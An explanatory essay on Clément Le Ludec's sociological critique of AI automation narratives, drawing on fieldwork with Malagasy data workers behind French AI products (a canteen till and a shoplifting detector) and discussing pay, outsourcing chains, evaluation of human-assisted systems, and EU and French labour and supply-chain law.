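# Clément Le Ludec's critique of automation narratives that hide human labour

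## Clément Le Ludec and his argument about automation

Clément Le Ludec is a French sociologist who studies the people who prepare the data AI systems learn from, check what the systems produce, and sometimes do by hand the work that a seller credits to the machine. Most of the people he writes about work in Madagascar for French companies. Companies, politicians and journalists often leave these people out, describing an AI product, or AI in general, as though the machine did all the work. Such accounts are automation narratives, and Le Ludec has argued against them in academic articles, in the press and, since October 2026, in a book, *Les damnés de la donnée*.

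Le Ludec came to the subject from public policy. According to *Clément Le Ludec*, his Internet Policy Review author page from his doctoral years, he had been a policy officer at the French digital council, which advises the government, and specialised in digital accessibility for people with disabilities. In 2018 he began working with the sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli on Digital Platform Labor (DiPLab), a research project then studying micro-workers in France. Micro-work is data work cut into very small tasks, for which online platforms pay by the piece. Data work includes all the human tasks of producing, sorting, labelling, checking and correcting data for AI systems.

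In *Ne pas voir le travail de données nécessaire à l’IA nous arrange*, an interview by the journalist Mathilde Saliou (2026) for the French technology site Next, Le Ludec recalls that project. For a year and a half, the team tried to find out whether micro-work in France was a supplement to people's income or real work that they needed to live on. The distinction was hard to maintain because many people in the sample lived on the *revenu de solidarité active*, France's minimum-income benefit. For someone in that position, Le Ludec says, 50 euros a month from micro-work matters more than the word "supplement" suggests.

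Research on the English-speaking market had shown that Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for micro-work, moved a great deal of annotation to India. (Annotation means labelling data so that a model can learn from it.) Few researchers had asked where French companies sent their annotation work, and Le Ludec took up that question in his doctorate. He told Saliou that he decided to look at French-speaking Africa when he obtained a doctoral contract. He did the research at Télécom Paris, an engineering school within the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and completed the thesis in 2024. Its title translates as "Humans behind artificial intelligence", and it examines the subcontracting of data work between France and Madagascar.

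Much of his published work is co-authored, which matters when attributing views to him. In *The problem with annotation* (2023), Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli traced two French AI products back to the Malagasy workers who helped make them. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), which he wrote with Tubaro, Casilli and others, extends the comparison to Venezuela. The publication database entry *Clément Le Ludec* also lists a December 2025 article in the journal *Digital Society*, "Who Decides When Artificial Intelligence Works?". *Les promesses laborieuses du numérique*, a call for papers by Le Ludec, Lomba and Vampo, is recent enough to cite work from 2026 and gives his affiliation as Télécom Paris, without a job title.

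### Data work and its three roles

Machine learning systems learn from examples that people have to prepare. In *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions* (The Conversation, 2023), Le Ludec and fellow researcher Maxime Cornet describe this data work as collecting, sorting, verifying and formatting the material that goes into a model. They add that the work varies with the algorithm's purpose.

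Tubaro, Casilli and Marion Coville sorted these forms into three roles in 2020, and Le Ludec's work builds on the same distinction. One role is preparation, the making of training data. For instance, a worker outlines each person in a set of video images so that a model can learn to recognise a human being. Another is verification, the checking of what a system has produced. Le Ludec and Cornet give the example of a worker who looks over the output of an invoice-processing tool and corrects the errors by hand.

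Another activity is impersonation, where a person does the task that the system is supposedly doing. For example, an app might promise to read receipts automatically while someone in another country looks at each photograph and types in the total. In the Polytechnique Insights interview *AI*, Casilli defines data work by the same three activities, but he calls this one "imitation" and qualifies it with "sometimes".

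Verification and impersonation differ partly in degree. A worker who corrects one invoice in fifty is checking a machine, but a worker who retypes most of them is closer to doing the machine's job, even if the contract and the screen look the same. So a company that describes its staff as quality control can be right one month and wrong another, depending on how well the model processes what customers send.

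### The book and the work around it

Raisons d'agir, the publishing house of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, released the 190-page *Les damnés de la donnée* on 2 October 2026. The title means roughly "the wretched of data" and echoes Frantz Fanon's 1961 anticolonial classic, *Les damnés de la terre*. The subtitle is *La subalternisation du travail de l'intelligence artificielle*. Subalternisation means placing and keeping data workers in subordinate positions, so the book is as much about hierarchy as about bad jobs.

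Saliou's interview appeared on the day of publication. In her summary, Le Ludec observes that people forget the data preparation behind the automation narratives that promote AI, although companies need that work to build and improve the technology. She also says he wants the industry to properly value annotators' expertise. On her account, he therefore rejects the view that annotation is unskilled clicking, which someone could hold even while regretting low pay in Madagascar.

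Karim Benjelloun (2026) published a second description of the book in *Tu aimes la sociologie ?*, on a local news site in the south of France. It appears to be the publisher's copy, with the title misprinted as *Les damnés des données*, and is blunter than Saliou's summary. According to this copy, the book's thesis is that AI companies rely on young, overqualified graduates who work in precarious conditions and have no career ahead of them. The copy places this in a long history of exploitation that rests on devaluing workers from the global South, and ends with the question of whether human work will still count in a world governed by AI. Publishers write such copy to sell books, so it is weaker evidence of Le Ludec's views than anything under his own name.

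Le Ludec is editing an issue of the *Journal des anthropologues* with Cédric Lomba and Charlotte Vampo on what their call for papers terms the promises of digital technology. By this they mean the stories, devices and practices that produce, stabilise and put into effect certain visions of the digital. The topic includes the automation narrative but is broader. They ask contributors to study who the promises are for and who makes them, suggesting states, companies, engineers, private schools, careers advisers and influencers. They also want to know how the technology job market looks to people at the bottom and in the middle of it, and what labour and material resources the promises require. They state that the issue should extend beyond micro-workers and platforms. They welcome theory only if it rests on fieldwork or engages with questions of method.

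The call covers any occupation that digital tools have changed, including call-centre and supermarket checkout work, and contributors are meant to consider class, race, gender and the legacy of colonialism together. Le Ludec started with a narrower subject: in 2018 he was studying workers in France who took tasks from a platform and did them at a computer.

The book's publisher, Raisons d'agir, also arranged for Le Ludec to speak in public. Benjelloun announced a bookshop discussion titled "Oh travail !" for 19 November 2026, with Le Ludec, Cyrine Gardes, Anne Lambert and Paul Martel. A round table of the same name was to follow on 27 November at the Point Éphémère, a Paris venue, for the publisher's thirtieth anniversary. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *30 ans de ‘Raisons d’agir’*, the organisers planned to question the story of the "end of work" by showing that capitalism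 is reshaping work in a conflictual and unequal way. Their description shows that Raisons d'agir places the book alongside other studies of work that oppose the idea that work is disappearing.

### Four claims

Le Ludec's argument against automation narratives contains four claims. A reader can accept some and reject others, and Le Ludec does not argue them all with equal force. All four are compatible with AI working. A camera system may be very good at its job and still have learned from thousands of images that people labelled by hand.

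Le Ludec states outright that companies need human labour both to build AI systems and to improve them. In the interview with Saliou, he mentions in passing that data tasks are necessary for the training and the continuous improvement of algorithmic systems. In *The problem with annotation*, he, Cornet and Casilli link the spread of machine learning to a growing demand for outsourced data workers. Few engineers would object to the basic point, but the word "continuous" matters. An automation narrative can easily accommodate people having once helped to train a model, but it is harder to reconcile with a continuing need for their labour. The claim does not depend on how much labour a given system needs, and it would hold even if the amount fell sharply as models improved.

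Some products also need people while they run. Le Ludec and Cornet make this claim by example. In The Conversation, they present the invoice tool as one of several forms that data work might take, and they do not estimate how many products resemble it. Towards the end of the article, they call data workers "essential to the functioning of our digital infrastructure", which is a stronger claim than the example alone supports. But the modest version needs only a few good cases to be true, and of the four claims it most undermines a sales pitch. A seller can honestly call a canteen till automatic if people labelled pictures of food before it shipped, but the word starts to mislead the buyer if a person has to step in whenever the till can't reliably identify a dish.

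Le Ludec's boldest claim is that AI reorganises work and moves it elsewhere more than it removes it. In the 2023 article, Le Ludec and colleagues go further, writing that commercial AI "does not displace employment by automating service jobs". They say it sends labour to the global South and so lengthens the outsourcing chain, the series of contracts that links an AI company to the workers who handle its data. Their flat denial covers commercial AI as a whole, though the article looks closely at two systems, a canteen checkout terminal and an algorithm for detecting shoplifters.

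The 2026 wording is more careful because it concedes that AI replaces some work. In the version Benjelloun published, AI does not *only* replace work but also reorganises it, shifts hierarchies between countries and fixes part of the workforce in subordinate posts. In the call for papers, Le Ludec and colleagues also include work that digital technology has replaced among the situations they want authors to study. A single well-documented case of service jobs lost to an AI product would refute the 2023 sentence, but the later wording is compatible with many such cases.

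Both versions of the argument also leave open how much work automation removes. Finding workers in Antananarivo behind an automated product shows that the product created or moved some work, but not how much work disappeared where the product is used. If a canteen replaces three cashiers with terminals, and the terminals keep one annotator busy for part of the week, some labour has moved but the total has shrunk. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to count the work in both places.

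The last claim is that it suits people to leave the labour out of sight. The mildest version is in the call for papers, where Le Ludec, Lomba and Vampo write that the habit of equating "digital" with "immaterial" tends to make the infrastructure, the organisations and the human work disappear from view. This can happen without anyone intending it. In The Conversation, Le Ludec and Cornet write that part of the bias in algorithms comes from how people carry out the data work, and that the reality of this work is "largely kept under wraps" by AI companies. They accuse the companies of concealing how the work is done, which is a narrower charge than concealing that anyone does it.

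The third version is the sentence that gave Saliou her headline, in which Le Ludec says that not seeing the data work AI needs "nous arrange" (suits *us*). The French verb is a mild word for being convenient and doesn't imply a plot. "Us" includes more people than the companies, since anyone who enjoys a cheap and apparently effortless product has a reason not to ask who is behind it. Below the headline, a mock sales pitch for a beautiful, magical automatic machine shows the sellers' interest, because a machine that runs by itself is easier to sell than one that comes with a staff.

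In the Polytechnique Insights interview, Casilli objects to the word "invisible" because a researcher who travels to Madagascar, Kenya or Brazil can easily meet the workers. He says their work is hidden instead. Le Ludec has described the work both ways; he and Cornet called data workers "the invisible cogs of our digital lives" in 2023. Casilli's word fits the argument better, since something can only be convenient to overlook if one could have seen it. But convenience is a motive, and motives are hard to infer from a product or a press release. One way to investigate them is to ask the people who run the companies how they organise data work. Le Ludec and Cornet started their investigation that way in Paris, before they went to Antananarivo.

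## Evidence from French AI firms and Malagasy workers

Le Ludec and Cornet began in March 2021 by interviewing 30 founders and employees at 22 AI firms in Paris. They asked how much data work the firms relied on and how the firms made sure the data was good enough to train a model. Most of the work was going to contractors in Madagascar, so the researchers continued their study there, first remotely and then in person. They interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten Malagasy companies and gathered questionnaires from 296 data workers. Their 2023 article in The Conversation summarises the results.

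Respondents typically lived in a city. Men made up 68% of the sample, 87% of respondents were under 34, and 75% had at least some higher education. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, including Le Ludec, add from the same fieldwork that workers often treat the job as a first step into the formal economy. Workers often moved sideways, for example from annotation to content moderation, but were rarely promoted.

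Le Ludec and Cornet found that most respondents in registered companies were permanent staff. A permanent post protects a worker less in Madagascar than in France, because employment law is less extensive and unions are weak. Many respondents also did not know their rights. *Where does AI come from?*, however, describes contracts in the same industry as often short because foreign demand fluctuates. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless permanent jobs were concentrated in a few of the firms.

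Most workers earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. Their team supervisors, who also tended to be Malagasy, earned 8 to 10 times as much. According to Casilli and colleagues, about half of an ordinary worker's pay was a performance bonus, so workers could earn much less in a slow month.

Whether the Malagasy workers' pay is low by local standards depends on the comparison. Le Ludec and Cornet call it tiny even for Madagascar. In the later studies, the team found that most of these workers earned more than people in the informal sector and about as much as others in outsourcing. Even so, several told the researchers that they could not save, or support a family in Antananarivo.

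The pay estimates in *The problem with annotation* are less usable. Le Ludec and colleagues estimate that a basic worker earns $50 and a manager $200 for a forty-hour week, and convert these sums to $0.41 and $1.70 an hour. But $50 for forty hours is $1.25 an hour. If the sums are monthly, the basic worker's rate falls to about $0.30. All three hourly rates for the basic worker are well below the average of $3.13 that the article cites for Amazon Mechanical Turk.

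### The outsourcing chain

American technology companies are at the top of the chain, renting storage and computing power to French AI firms. A French firm adapts an existing model to a particular job and sells the result as a service to clients such as caterers or supermarkets. It pays a Malagasy company to label the training data, and that company pays the annotators, with each company in the chain keeping a share of the money.

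Smaller businesses, often unregistered, operate below the registered contractors and get work when those contractors are short of staff. Some of these informal businesses also find their own clients. Tubaro and colleagues describe workers with a good reputation on an international platform who win tasks there and share them with relatives and friends. The helpers work in a living room or a cybercafé, with no employment contract.

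Le Ludec and Cornet say that the length of the chain partly explains the low pay. According to the 2023 journal article, however, annotation makes up only 1% to 5% of the cost of an AI project, which complicates this explanation. A French firm could pay its contractor twice as much and the project's cost would rise by 5% at most. Firms could therefore afford to fund better wages, though a contractor might not pass the extra money on.

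Instructions pass down the chain much more directly than money does. Le Ludec and colleagues observed this at a start-up they call Automatik, where they had access to the Slack chat workspace the firm shared with its contractor. Staff in Paris wrote a guide to the labels. Malagasy team leaders discussed it with them, trained the annotators, and began checking the output an hour or two after a job started. Team leaders sent cases they couldn't settle to Paris. The annotators worked in Automatik's own software, which let the firm monitor their performance.

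Automatik's chief executive said that the firm liked to "keep a hand on almost-employees". He preferred a contractor to a micro-work platform mainly because it allowed strong ties with the annotators. The chief technology officer said that the firm had tried looking at Amazon's platform but soon dropped it, because the quality was poor and they wanted people who would build up expertise. Casilli and colleagues describe a "quasi-employee" relationship that spares the client the duties of an employer under French law. French clients also place their own middle managers with the contractors, and foreigners hold most of these posts. This is relevant to the subalternisation in Le Ludec's subtitle, because even annotators who become very good at the work have almost no higher posts to move into.

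Madagascar had the right conditions for this business long before workers there labelled images for AI. In 1989 the government created tax-free zones for the textile industry, and French companies began setting up there in the early 1990s, notably for digital publishing. When Le Ludec and Cornet wrote, 26 of the 48 digital service companies in the zones were French-owned and nine were Malagasy-owned. Call centres and data-entry firms already had French clients, so they could add annotation to their services.

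French firms could also hire graduates in Madagascar who spoke fluent French, as about a quarter of the population does. Le Ludec and Cornet use researcher Jan Padios's term "colonial recall" for this pattern, in which former colonies supply business services to the countries that once ruled them. Annotators need French for the guides, the training and the questions they send to Paris, but not for tasks such as drawing a line around a plate of food. One of the two start-ups in the 2023 journal article also used a contractor in Indonesia, which has no comparable tie to France. Colonial history made Madagascar convenient for French firms, but cheap labour may matter more.

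### The canteen till

Automatik's product was a checkout terminal for a multinational caterer, which the article calls CanteenCorp. A camera photographs the diner's tray, and a model identifies the dishes so that the terminal can work out the bill and take payment. When the model can't identify a dish, the terminal offers the diner three possible dishes to choose from, and if that fails, a canteen employee identifies the food.

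The annotators in Antananarivo work on stored photographs. They outline each item of food and sort it into a complicated set of labels, and some specialise in starters or main courses. Their work continues after the terminal is in use, because the model won't recognise new dishes, plates or cutlery until someone has labelled examples. After finding that diners were putting their phones on their trays, Automatik asked the annotators to mark the phones so that it could blur them.

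CanteenCorp expected a terminal that would need very little human intervention. That seems a fair description of the moment of payment, when diners do much of the remaining human work themselves. They don't see the labelling. The case is good evidence for Le Ludec's claim that AI systems need human labour continuously, but it does not support the idea that someone far away is secretly running the till.

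### The shoplifting detector

The other start-up, which the article calls AIView, sold shops software for their existing surveillance cameras. Its website described an algorithm that detected "gestures associated with theft" in "real time" and sent an alert with a link to the video to staff phones. AIView said on social media that it supplied almost 5,000 cameras in more than 100 stores, in France and three other countries.

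Before the service started, AIView's technicians visited the shop and studied its recordings to decide on labels. The contractors trained annotators on examples of theft and of ordinary shopping. Annotators then received clips of six to eight seconds and had less than a minute to spot a theft. They labelled a customer putting a product in a personal bag as "theft" and a child breaking a bottle as "suspicious". The label triggered the alert, which a cashier, guard or manager in the shop could act on. The annotators worked in shifts covering nights and weekends.

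Le Ludec and colleagues concluded that these workers were watching something close to a livestream and acting as remote security guards. This is impersonation, because people did the detection that AIView credited to its algorithm. The researchers suspected that the software only picked out human figures. The workers also labelled stored clips and checked one another's labels, so their job included preparation and verification.

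That suspicion rests on what the annotators said about their tasks, and they may not know why the software sent them a particular clip. The researchers did not report testing the software, and five of the eight start-up employees they interviewed worked for Automatik.

AIView's software appears to have done some sorting. The company advertised 5,000 cameras, though that number may be inflated. Without a filter, watching that many cameras one clip at a time would take about 5,000 people on every shift, and the contractor at the centre of the study employed around 100. Even if the system forwarded only clips with a person in them, a busy supermarket would produce far too many. AIView may therefore have had a weak theft detector whose mistakes people screened out, which would be closer to verification than to impersonation. In either case, a person in Madagascar decided whether to alert the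 shop, while AIView said on its website that an algorithm did this.

Even with human review, the system sent frequent alerts. One store manager reported an alert every minute from the first floor and every thirty seconds from the ground floor, and asked AIView to stop sending alerts about shopping bags.

The team has since described the case with more certainty. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro and colleagues write that workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo did the detection manually, citing the 2023 article, in which the software's role was still a guess. Le Ludec and other co-authors returned to AIView in *Who makes the images legible?* (2025) and also studied AICity, a system for monitoring public spaces. They conclude that automatic surveillance "always relies on human mediators", meaning the annotators who prepare the data and the video operators who interpret the output. Two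 systems are limited evidence for a claim about what "always" happens. The claim is also milder than the one about impersonation, because even an operator who looks at an alert before acting on it counts as a mediator.

Public descriptions of the technology have changed little. Euronews (2026) reports that thousands of French supermarkets now use AI to detect shoplifters, with software that analyses live footage and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. This may accurately describe current systems, but AIView's website described its product in much the same way, so a customer could not tell from such a description whether anyone was reviewing the clips.

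### Madagascar beside other countries

The same research group has surveyed data workers elsewhere, which helps to show which findings are particular to Madagascar and which are typical of data work. The table below draws on The Conversation, Casilli and colleagues, and *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025). The samples differ in date and method, so only large differences are meaningful.

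| Country | Main route to the work | Sex | Age | Education | Place in workers' income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madagascar | Small local companies, some informal | 68% men | 87% under 34 | 75% have some higher education | Main income, usually full time |
| Venezuela | International platforms | Two thirds men | 70% under 35 | Over half have a degree | Main income for three quarters |
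| Brazil | International platforms | Almost two thirds women | As young as in Venezuela | Degree holders as numerous as those with secondary school only | Only income for about a third |
| Egypt | International platforms | 76% men | 74% aged 18 to 34 | 70% have at least a bachelor's degree | Three quarters need it to pay their bills |
| France | A national platform | Mostly women | Almost two thirds aged 25 to 44 | Two in five have a degree | Supplement for over two thirds |

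Workers nearly everywhere are poorly paid and well educated. The Egyptian platform workers averaged $1.22 an hour, more than a Malagasy annotator made in a full-time job, but they found only about 12 hours of work a week and took home $59 a month. Venezuelans who solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, typically earned $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand.

Madagascar differs from most of the other countries because of its companies. Home internet there is too expensive for many people to work on platforms, so firms provide the office, the computer and the connection. Workers see their colleagues every day and have a steadier income than people on platforms. In Venezuela, where people work from home, power cuts and old computers cause mistakes for which workers may lose their pay. One platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because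 their work was supposedly poor.

The sex of the workers varies with the type of employer as well as the country. Egyptian platform workers are mostly men, but some of the managers the team interviewed at data companies in Cairo employed mainly young unmarried women. The colonial link to France is specific to the French-speaking part of the trade. Venezuelans work mainly for clients in the United States, and the Cairo companies serve China and the Gulf.

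Tubaro and colleagues found preparation in every setting, while verification and impersonation tended to go to companies or to platforms that manage their workers closely. They suggest that clients whose products depend on impersonation need discretion, which a contractor with its own staff can offer. If so, researchers are more likely to find a case like AIView in Antananarivo than on an open platform, and Madagascar is a poor basis for estimating how common impersonation is in data work as a whole. Platform workers may also do more impersonation than anyone realises, because someone who sees one isolated task can't tell what it is for.

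### The reach of the evidence

Both case studies depended on access granted by a start-up. Automatik introduced the researchers to its contractor, and the article discloses that a French AI start-up helped to pay the interviewees. A firm that lets sociologists read its internal messages probably has less to hide than most. The study was still not flattering, because AIView used the same contractor and the researchers learned of the impersonation by interviewing the annotators. As a result of this access, much of the evidence on both products comes from one workplace of about 100 people.

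Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The 2023 journal article reports interviews with 26 data workers, but its methods section lists 21 on one product and seven on the other, and attaches each company's name to the wrong product. *Where does AI come from?* gives the number of workers surveyed as 294 instead of 296, and counts 215 interviews in Madagascar, while The Conversation reports 147. The larger interview count may include later or less formal conversations. These discrepancies would not change the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

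The age of the evidence is a bigger problem. The team did its Malagasy fieldwork in 2021 and 2022, largely before the release of ChatGPT, when the software in each product was still that of a young company. Tubaro and colleagues note that impersonation can be the first step in building a machine learning system, because the labels people produce while doing the job can train a model to do it later. AIView had launched only in 2018, and a single round of interviews could not establish whether its annotators were a temporary measure or a permanent part of the product. The wage figures are also out of date, because Madagascar raised its minimum wage from 1 March 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Updated in Madagascar from 01 March 2026* (2026).

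More recent reports show that the trade continues but don't measure its size. *In Madagascar, call centre activity partly spared by protesters* (2025), published by the trade magazine En-Contact during the country's unrest in autumn 2025, reported that large French companies still sent customer service or data labelling to the island. In the Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), a journalist describes using Le Ludec and Cornet's research to help trace many French AI companies to Malagasy contractors, one of which can employ up to 300 people. The journalist also met annotators who had worked on the software of Veesion, a French company that sells theft detection. This investigation is partly independent support for the outsourcing chain, but it can't confirm the AIView case because Le Ludec and colleagues changed all the company names.

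The next survey may find a smaller workforce. Participants at a July 2026 round table on AI in Madagascar expected data-entry workers to be the first in the country to feel AI's effects, according to a write-up by the diaspora group Zama (2026). This was opinion, and the write-up's figure of more than 190,000 IT jobs already lost is for the United States.

The studies also cannot show what share of AI products depend on people in these ways. Le Ludec and Cornet spoke to 22 firms in one city, and the detailed reconstructions cover two products, both of which interpret images. The Pulitzer Center journalist started from a list of 771 French AI companies and identified around 30 in computer vision, but the list doesn't include who handles their data. To estimate the share, researchers would need to take a random sample of products and find out who labelled the data for each one and whether anyone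 steps in while it runs. They would need access to the companies that make these products, including those with the most to hide.

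## What hidden labour means for judging and governing AI

Nobody has counted how many AI products depend on hidden workers, so a buyer has no general figure for how far to trust a claim of automation. The buyer needs to check each product separately, mainly to find out when people do the work.

Human labour done before a system runs doesn't make the system's abilities any less real. The model in Automatik's canteen till can now recognise many dishes without the annotators who outlined them. A seller who doesn't mention the annotators denies them credit but doesn't exaggerate what the till can do. However, an ability can become outdated, as the till's does when the menu changes. Developers can also train a model on the same examples that a later test uses, and then a high score is weak evidence of how well the model handles new material.

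When people do part of a system's work while it runs, the customer sees only the combined result and may credit all of it to the software. These people may be nearby or unpaid. At a canteen till where diners correct the model's mistakes, for example, an evaluator who counted correct bills would be measuring the model and the diners together. Le Ludec and colleagues ask, "Who catches the algorithm when it slips?" They argue that the answer strongly influences how a company organises the work behind its product.

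### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft detector flags 1,000 clips from a shop's cameras, and 100 of them show a theft. Reviewers watch all 1,000 and pass on 100 alerts, of which 90 are correct. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so the shop sees a precision of 90%, while the software alone has a precision of 10%. At 30 seconds a clip, the review takes eight hours and twenty minutes.

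The 10% is a slightly unfair measure of the software, because a seller without reviewers would set the detector to flag fewer clips. That would probably raise its precision but make it miss more thefts, so an evaluator also needs its recall, the share of all thefts that it catches. The example doesn't include recall, because nobody has looked at the clips that the software ignored.

Suppose the software improves and flags only 200 clips, including the same 100 thefts, and the reviewers pass on the same 100 alerts as before. The review takes an hour and forty minutes, but the shop still sees 90%, so it can't tell the better detector from the worse one.

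Whether the worse detector is worth selling depends on reviewers' wages. The longer review costs about €5 or €6 in wages at the monthly pay that Le Ludec and Cornet found in Madagascar, assuming a forty-hour week, and about €100 at the French minimum wage of just over €12 an hour. A detector that would be too expensive to run with reviewers in Paris may therefore be a viable product with reviewers in Antananarivo.

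A buyer or an evaluator would need to ask the seller:

- How often does a person see the input before the customer gets the result, and how often does that person change it?
- What are the software's precision and recall on the customer's own material, with nobody reviewing?
- How long does a result take, and does the delay grow at night, on public holidays or when demand jumps?
- What happens when no reviewer is available?
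- How much new labelling does the system need each month to stay as accurate as it is now?
- Who employs the reviewers, where are they, and what can they see of the customer's data?

For a single shop, it is often reasonable to care only whether the alerts are right, and human review may be the most sensible part of the product. The hidden labour matters more to a chain that wants to go from ten shops to a thousand, because adding reviewers costs more than copying software. It also matters to anyone who takes the product as evidence of what AI can do.

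### Results that no worker could have supplied

The obvious objection to a sceptical reading of all this is what the most capable models can do. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Hidden workers can't account for this, because nobody had a proof to type in the way someone in a call centre can type in the total from a receipt.

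People still contributed to the result before the models were in operation. The models learned from human writing, including generations of mathematics, and companies also pay people to write and grade training examples. This labour is relevant to who deserves credit, and perhaps payment, for what a model does, but the proof is still the model's work. Le Ludec's critique is therefore useful for challenging particular product claims and accounts that leave out contributors. It doesn't establish a general limit on what AI can do, and a reader who knew only the AIView case could easily underestimate current systems.

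Le Ludec draws only some of these inferences himself. With Cornet and Casilli, he goes beyond the AIView case to argue that a client who buys an AI solution is buying a production process rather than a finished algorithm. That is close to the warning about labour during operation. But Le Ludec and his colleagues were studying how companies organise work, and they don't measure the software's accuracy with and without people. Others extended their work to produce the arithmetic, the buyer's questions and the reply about frontier models. Any claim that AI's abilities in general are fake also comes from others, and the two cases Le Ludec and his colleagues studied could not support it.

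### From legal status to expertise

Le Ludec's policy proposals have changed along with the workers he studied. In *Quel statut pour les petits doigts de l’intelligence artificielle ?*, Le Ludec, Wahal and colleagues (2020) asked what legal status micro-workers in France should have. The great majority were neither employees nor registered as self-employed. The platforms' promoters often described the workers' pay as a kind of compensation, like the money from selling a second-hand item online.

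Le Ludec and colleagues treated micro-work as another "uberised" job. They argued that it exposes workers to risks that existing legal statuses cover poorly or not at all. Some platforms nevertheless subordinate workers, which normally indicates an employment relationship. The article ends with options for regulation then under study in France and Europe.

Employee status would help the Malagasy annotators less than it would help platform workers who are not recognised as employees, since most annotators in registered companies already had permanent contracts. *Where does AI come from?*, which Le Ludec co-wrote, makes the general point that supply chains differ in how they disadvantage workers in pay, job security and working conditions. Annotators who have an employer but take direction from a client abroad need protections that bind that client.

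By 2023, Le Ludec was calling for regulation. In the journal article, Le Ludec and colleagues say it should make the companies at the top of the chain responsible towards their subcontractors. They also want companies to document how they annotate data, and governments to consider the whole production chain when they assess AI's effect on jobs. In The Conversation, Le Ludec and Cornet argue that truly ethical AI requires ethical standards for working conditions in the sector.

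They connect this demand to the bias that data work can introduce, and the shoplifting detector shows how this could happen. A small rectangular object that a shopper slips into a pocket could be stolen chocolate or the shopper's own phone. The annotator has to decide quickly, and the client may not have provided a label for the case. If annotators tend to mark such gestures as suspicious, a model trained on their labels will too, and guards will approach more innocent customers.

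Poor conditions plausibly make this worse, since workers who depend on performance bonuses have a reason to hurry. But neither 2023 text compares the labels of well-paid and badly paid annotators. Automatik's chief executive thought the real quality problem was the diversity of the pictures, which the annotators don't choose. If the bias comes mostly from the pictures and the start-up's labelling guides, higher wages in Antananarivo won't remove it. The argument for decent conditions is stronger when it rests on what the workers are owed, because it then holds even if their labels are perfect.

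According to Saliou, Le Ludec proposed in 2026 that annotators' expertise be properly recognised. The earlier fieldwork supports this well. Human resources managers at the annotation company said workers had noticed shoppers hiding products in their clothes, a technique no label covered. The company reported it, and AIView added labels. Automatik's chief executive said that annotators, who knew the firm's tools well, told it how to improve them. Yet Le Ludec and colleagues found that the workers considered the job "menial" compared with data science.

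Recognition can cost a company little if it only thanks its annotators on its website and leaves their pay unchanged. Given what the team found about blocked promotion, more serious recognition would mean opening up the middle-management posts that foreigners now mostly hold and paying specialist annotators more as they gain experience. Clients could agree to this without a new law, but a client with contractors in Madagascar and Indonesia can also move its work to whichever is cheaper.

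### Casilli and the lawyers

Casilli has made more specific legal proposals, without Le Ludec, in a newspaper article with Intérêt à agir, a group of French lawyers. Casilli, in *IA : trois mesures urgentes pour protéger les travailleurs de la donnée*, published by Libération in November 2023, argues that AI is one more global value chain, built on subcontracting like the ones before it. Existing remedies for such chains should therefore apply. He and the lawyers start from the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights and derive three measures:

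- States should set clear requirements for companies. The AI Act, then under negotiation, could make producers, importers and professional users of AI responsible for the social conditions in which people made it.
- Companies that sell or profit from AI based on human labour should actively look for risks to workers in their supply chains and reduce them.
- States should give victims access to a remedy. France's duty of vigilance law already offers one, and French trade unions have the standing to use it.

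Libération's introduction credits AI's progress to at least 150 million people, but these measures would help fewer people than that. The World Bank estimate in the article, 154 to 435 million, covers everyone who works for a digital platform, only some of whom are data workers.

### What the law reaches

The first measure failed when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 without making anyone responsible for data workers' conditions. Three other laws deal with work or supply chains, but none would cover the typical case in Le Ludec's fieldwork, a Malagasy contractor working for a French start-up with about 70 employees.

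| Law | Who must comply | Does it protect the contractor's workers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Mainly companies that supply or use AI in the EU, whatever their size | No, it regulates AI systems and not the jobs behind them |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Digital platforms that organise work done in the EU | No, they work outside the EU and for an ordinary company |
| French duty of vigilance law | French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, subsidiaries included | Not through the start-up, possibly through a large client |
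| EU due diligence directive, as amended in 2026 | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, from July 2029 | Not through the start-up, possibly through a very large client |

The AI Act partly meets the 2023 request for documentation. Suppliers of high-risk systems must describe their labelling procedures in a technical file, which authorities can demand to see. A canteen till is not high-risk, and a theft detector that analyses gestures without identifying people or reading their emotions probably isn't either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but it has no equivalent rule for products that present a person's work as a machine's.

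The Platform Work Directive addresses the problem that Le Ludec and his co-authors raised in 2020. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. They must presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies to foreign platforms. It could benefit a micro-worker in Lille, but not someone doing the same tasks outside the EU, in Antananarivo for example.

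Whether the two supply-chain laws apply depends on a company's size, so the client, CanteenCorp, matters more than the start-up, Automatik. CanteenCorp has more than 13,000 employees. If its head office is in France, it must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by its subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, including Automatik. It is less clear whether the plan must cover Automatik's own contractor, because the law refers to suppliers with which the company has an established commercial relationship.

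The EU directive includes indirect suppliers, but CanteenCorp would probably fall below the turnover threshold. With 13,000 staff, it would need revenue of about €115,000 per employee to reach it, which is high for a catering business. AIView's customers are shops, and a national supermarket chain could meet both the staff and turnover thresholds.

Some AI work in Madagascar is also done more directly for large French companies. Casilli and the lawyers say that Malagasy workers, recruited through subcontractors, detected undeclared swimming pools in France for the consultancy Capgemini, which is far above the threshold of the French vigilance law. A union that wanted to test the law on data work would do better to begin with Capgemini than with a start-up.

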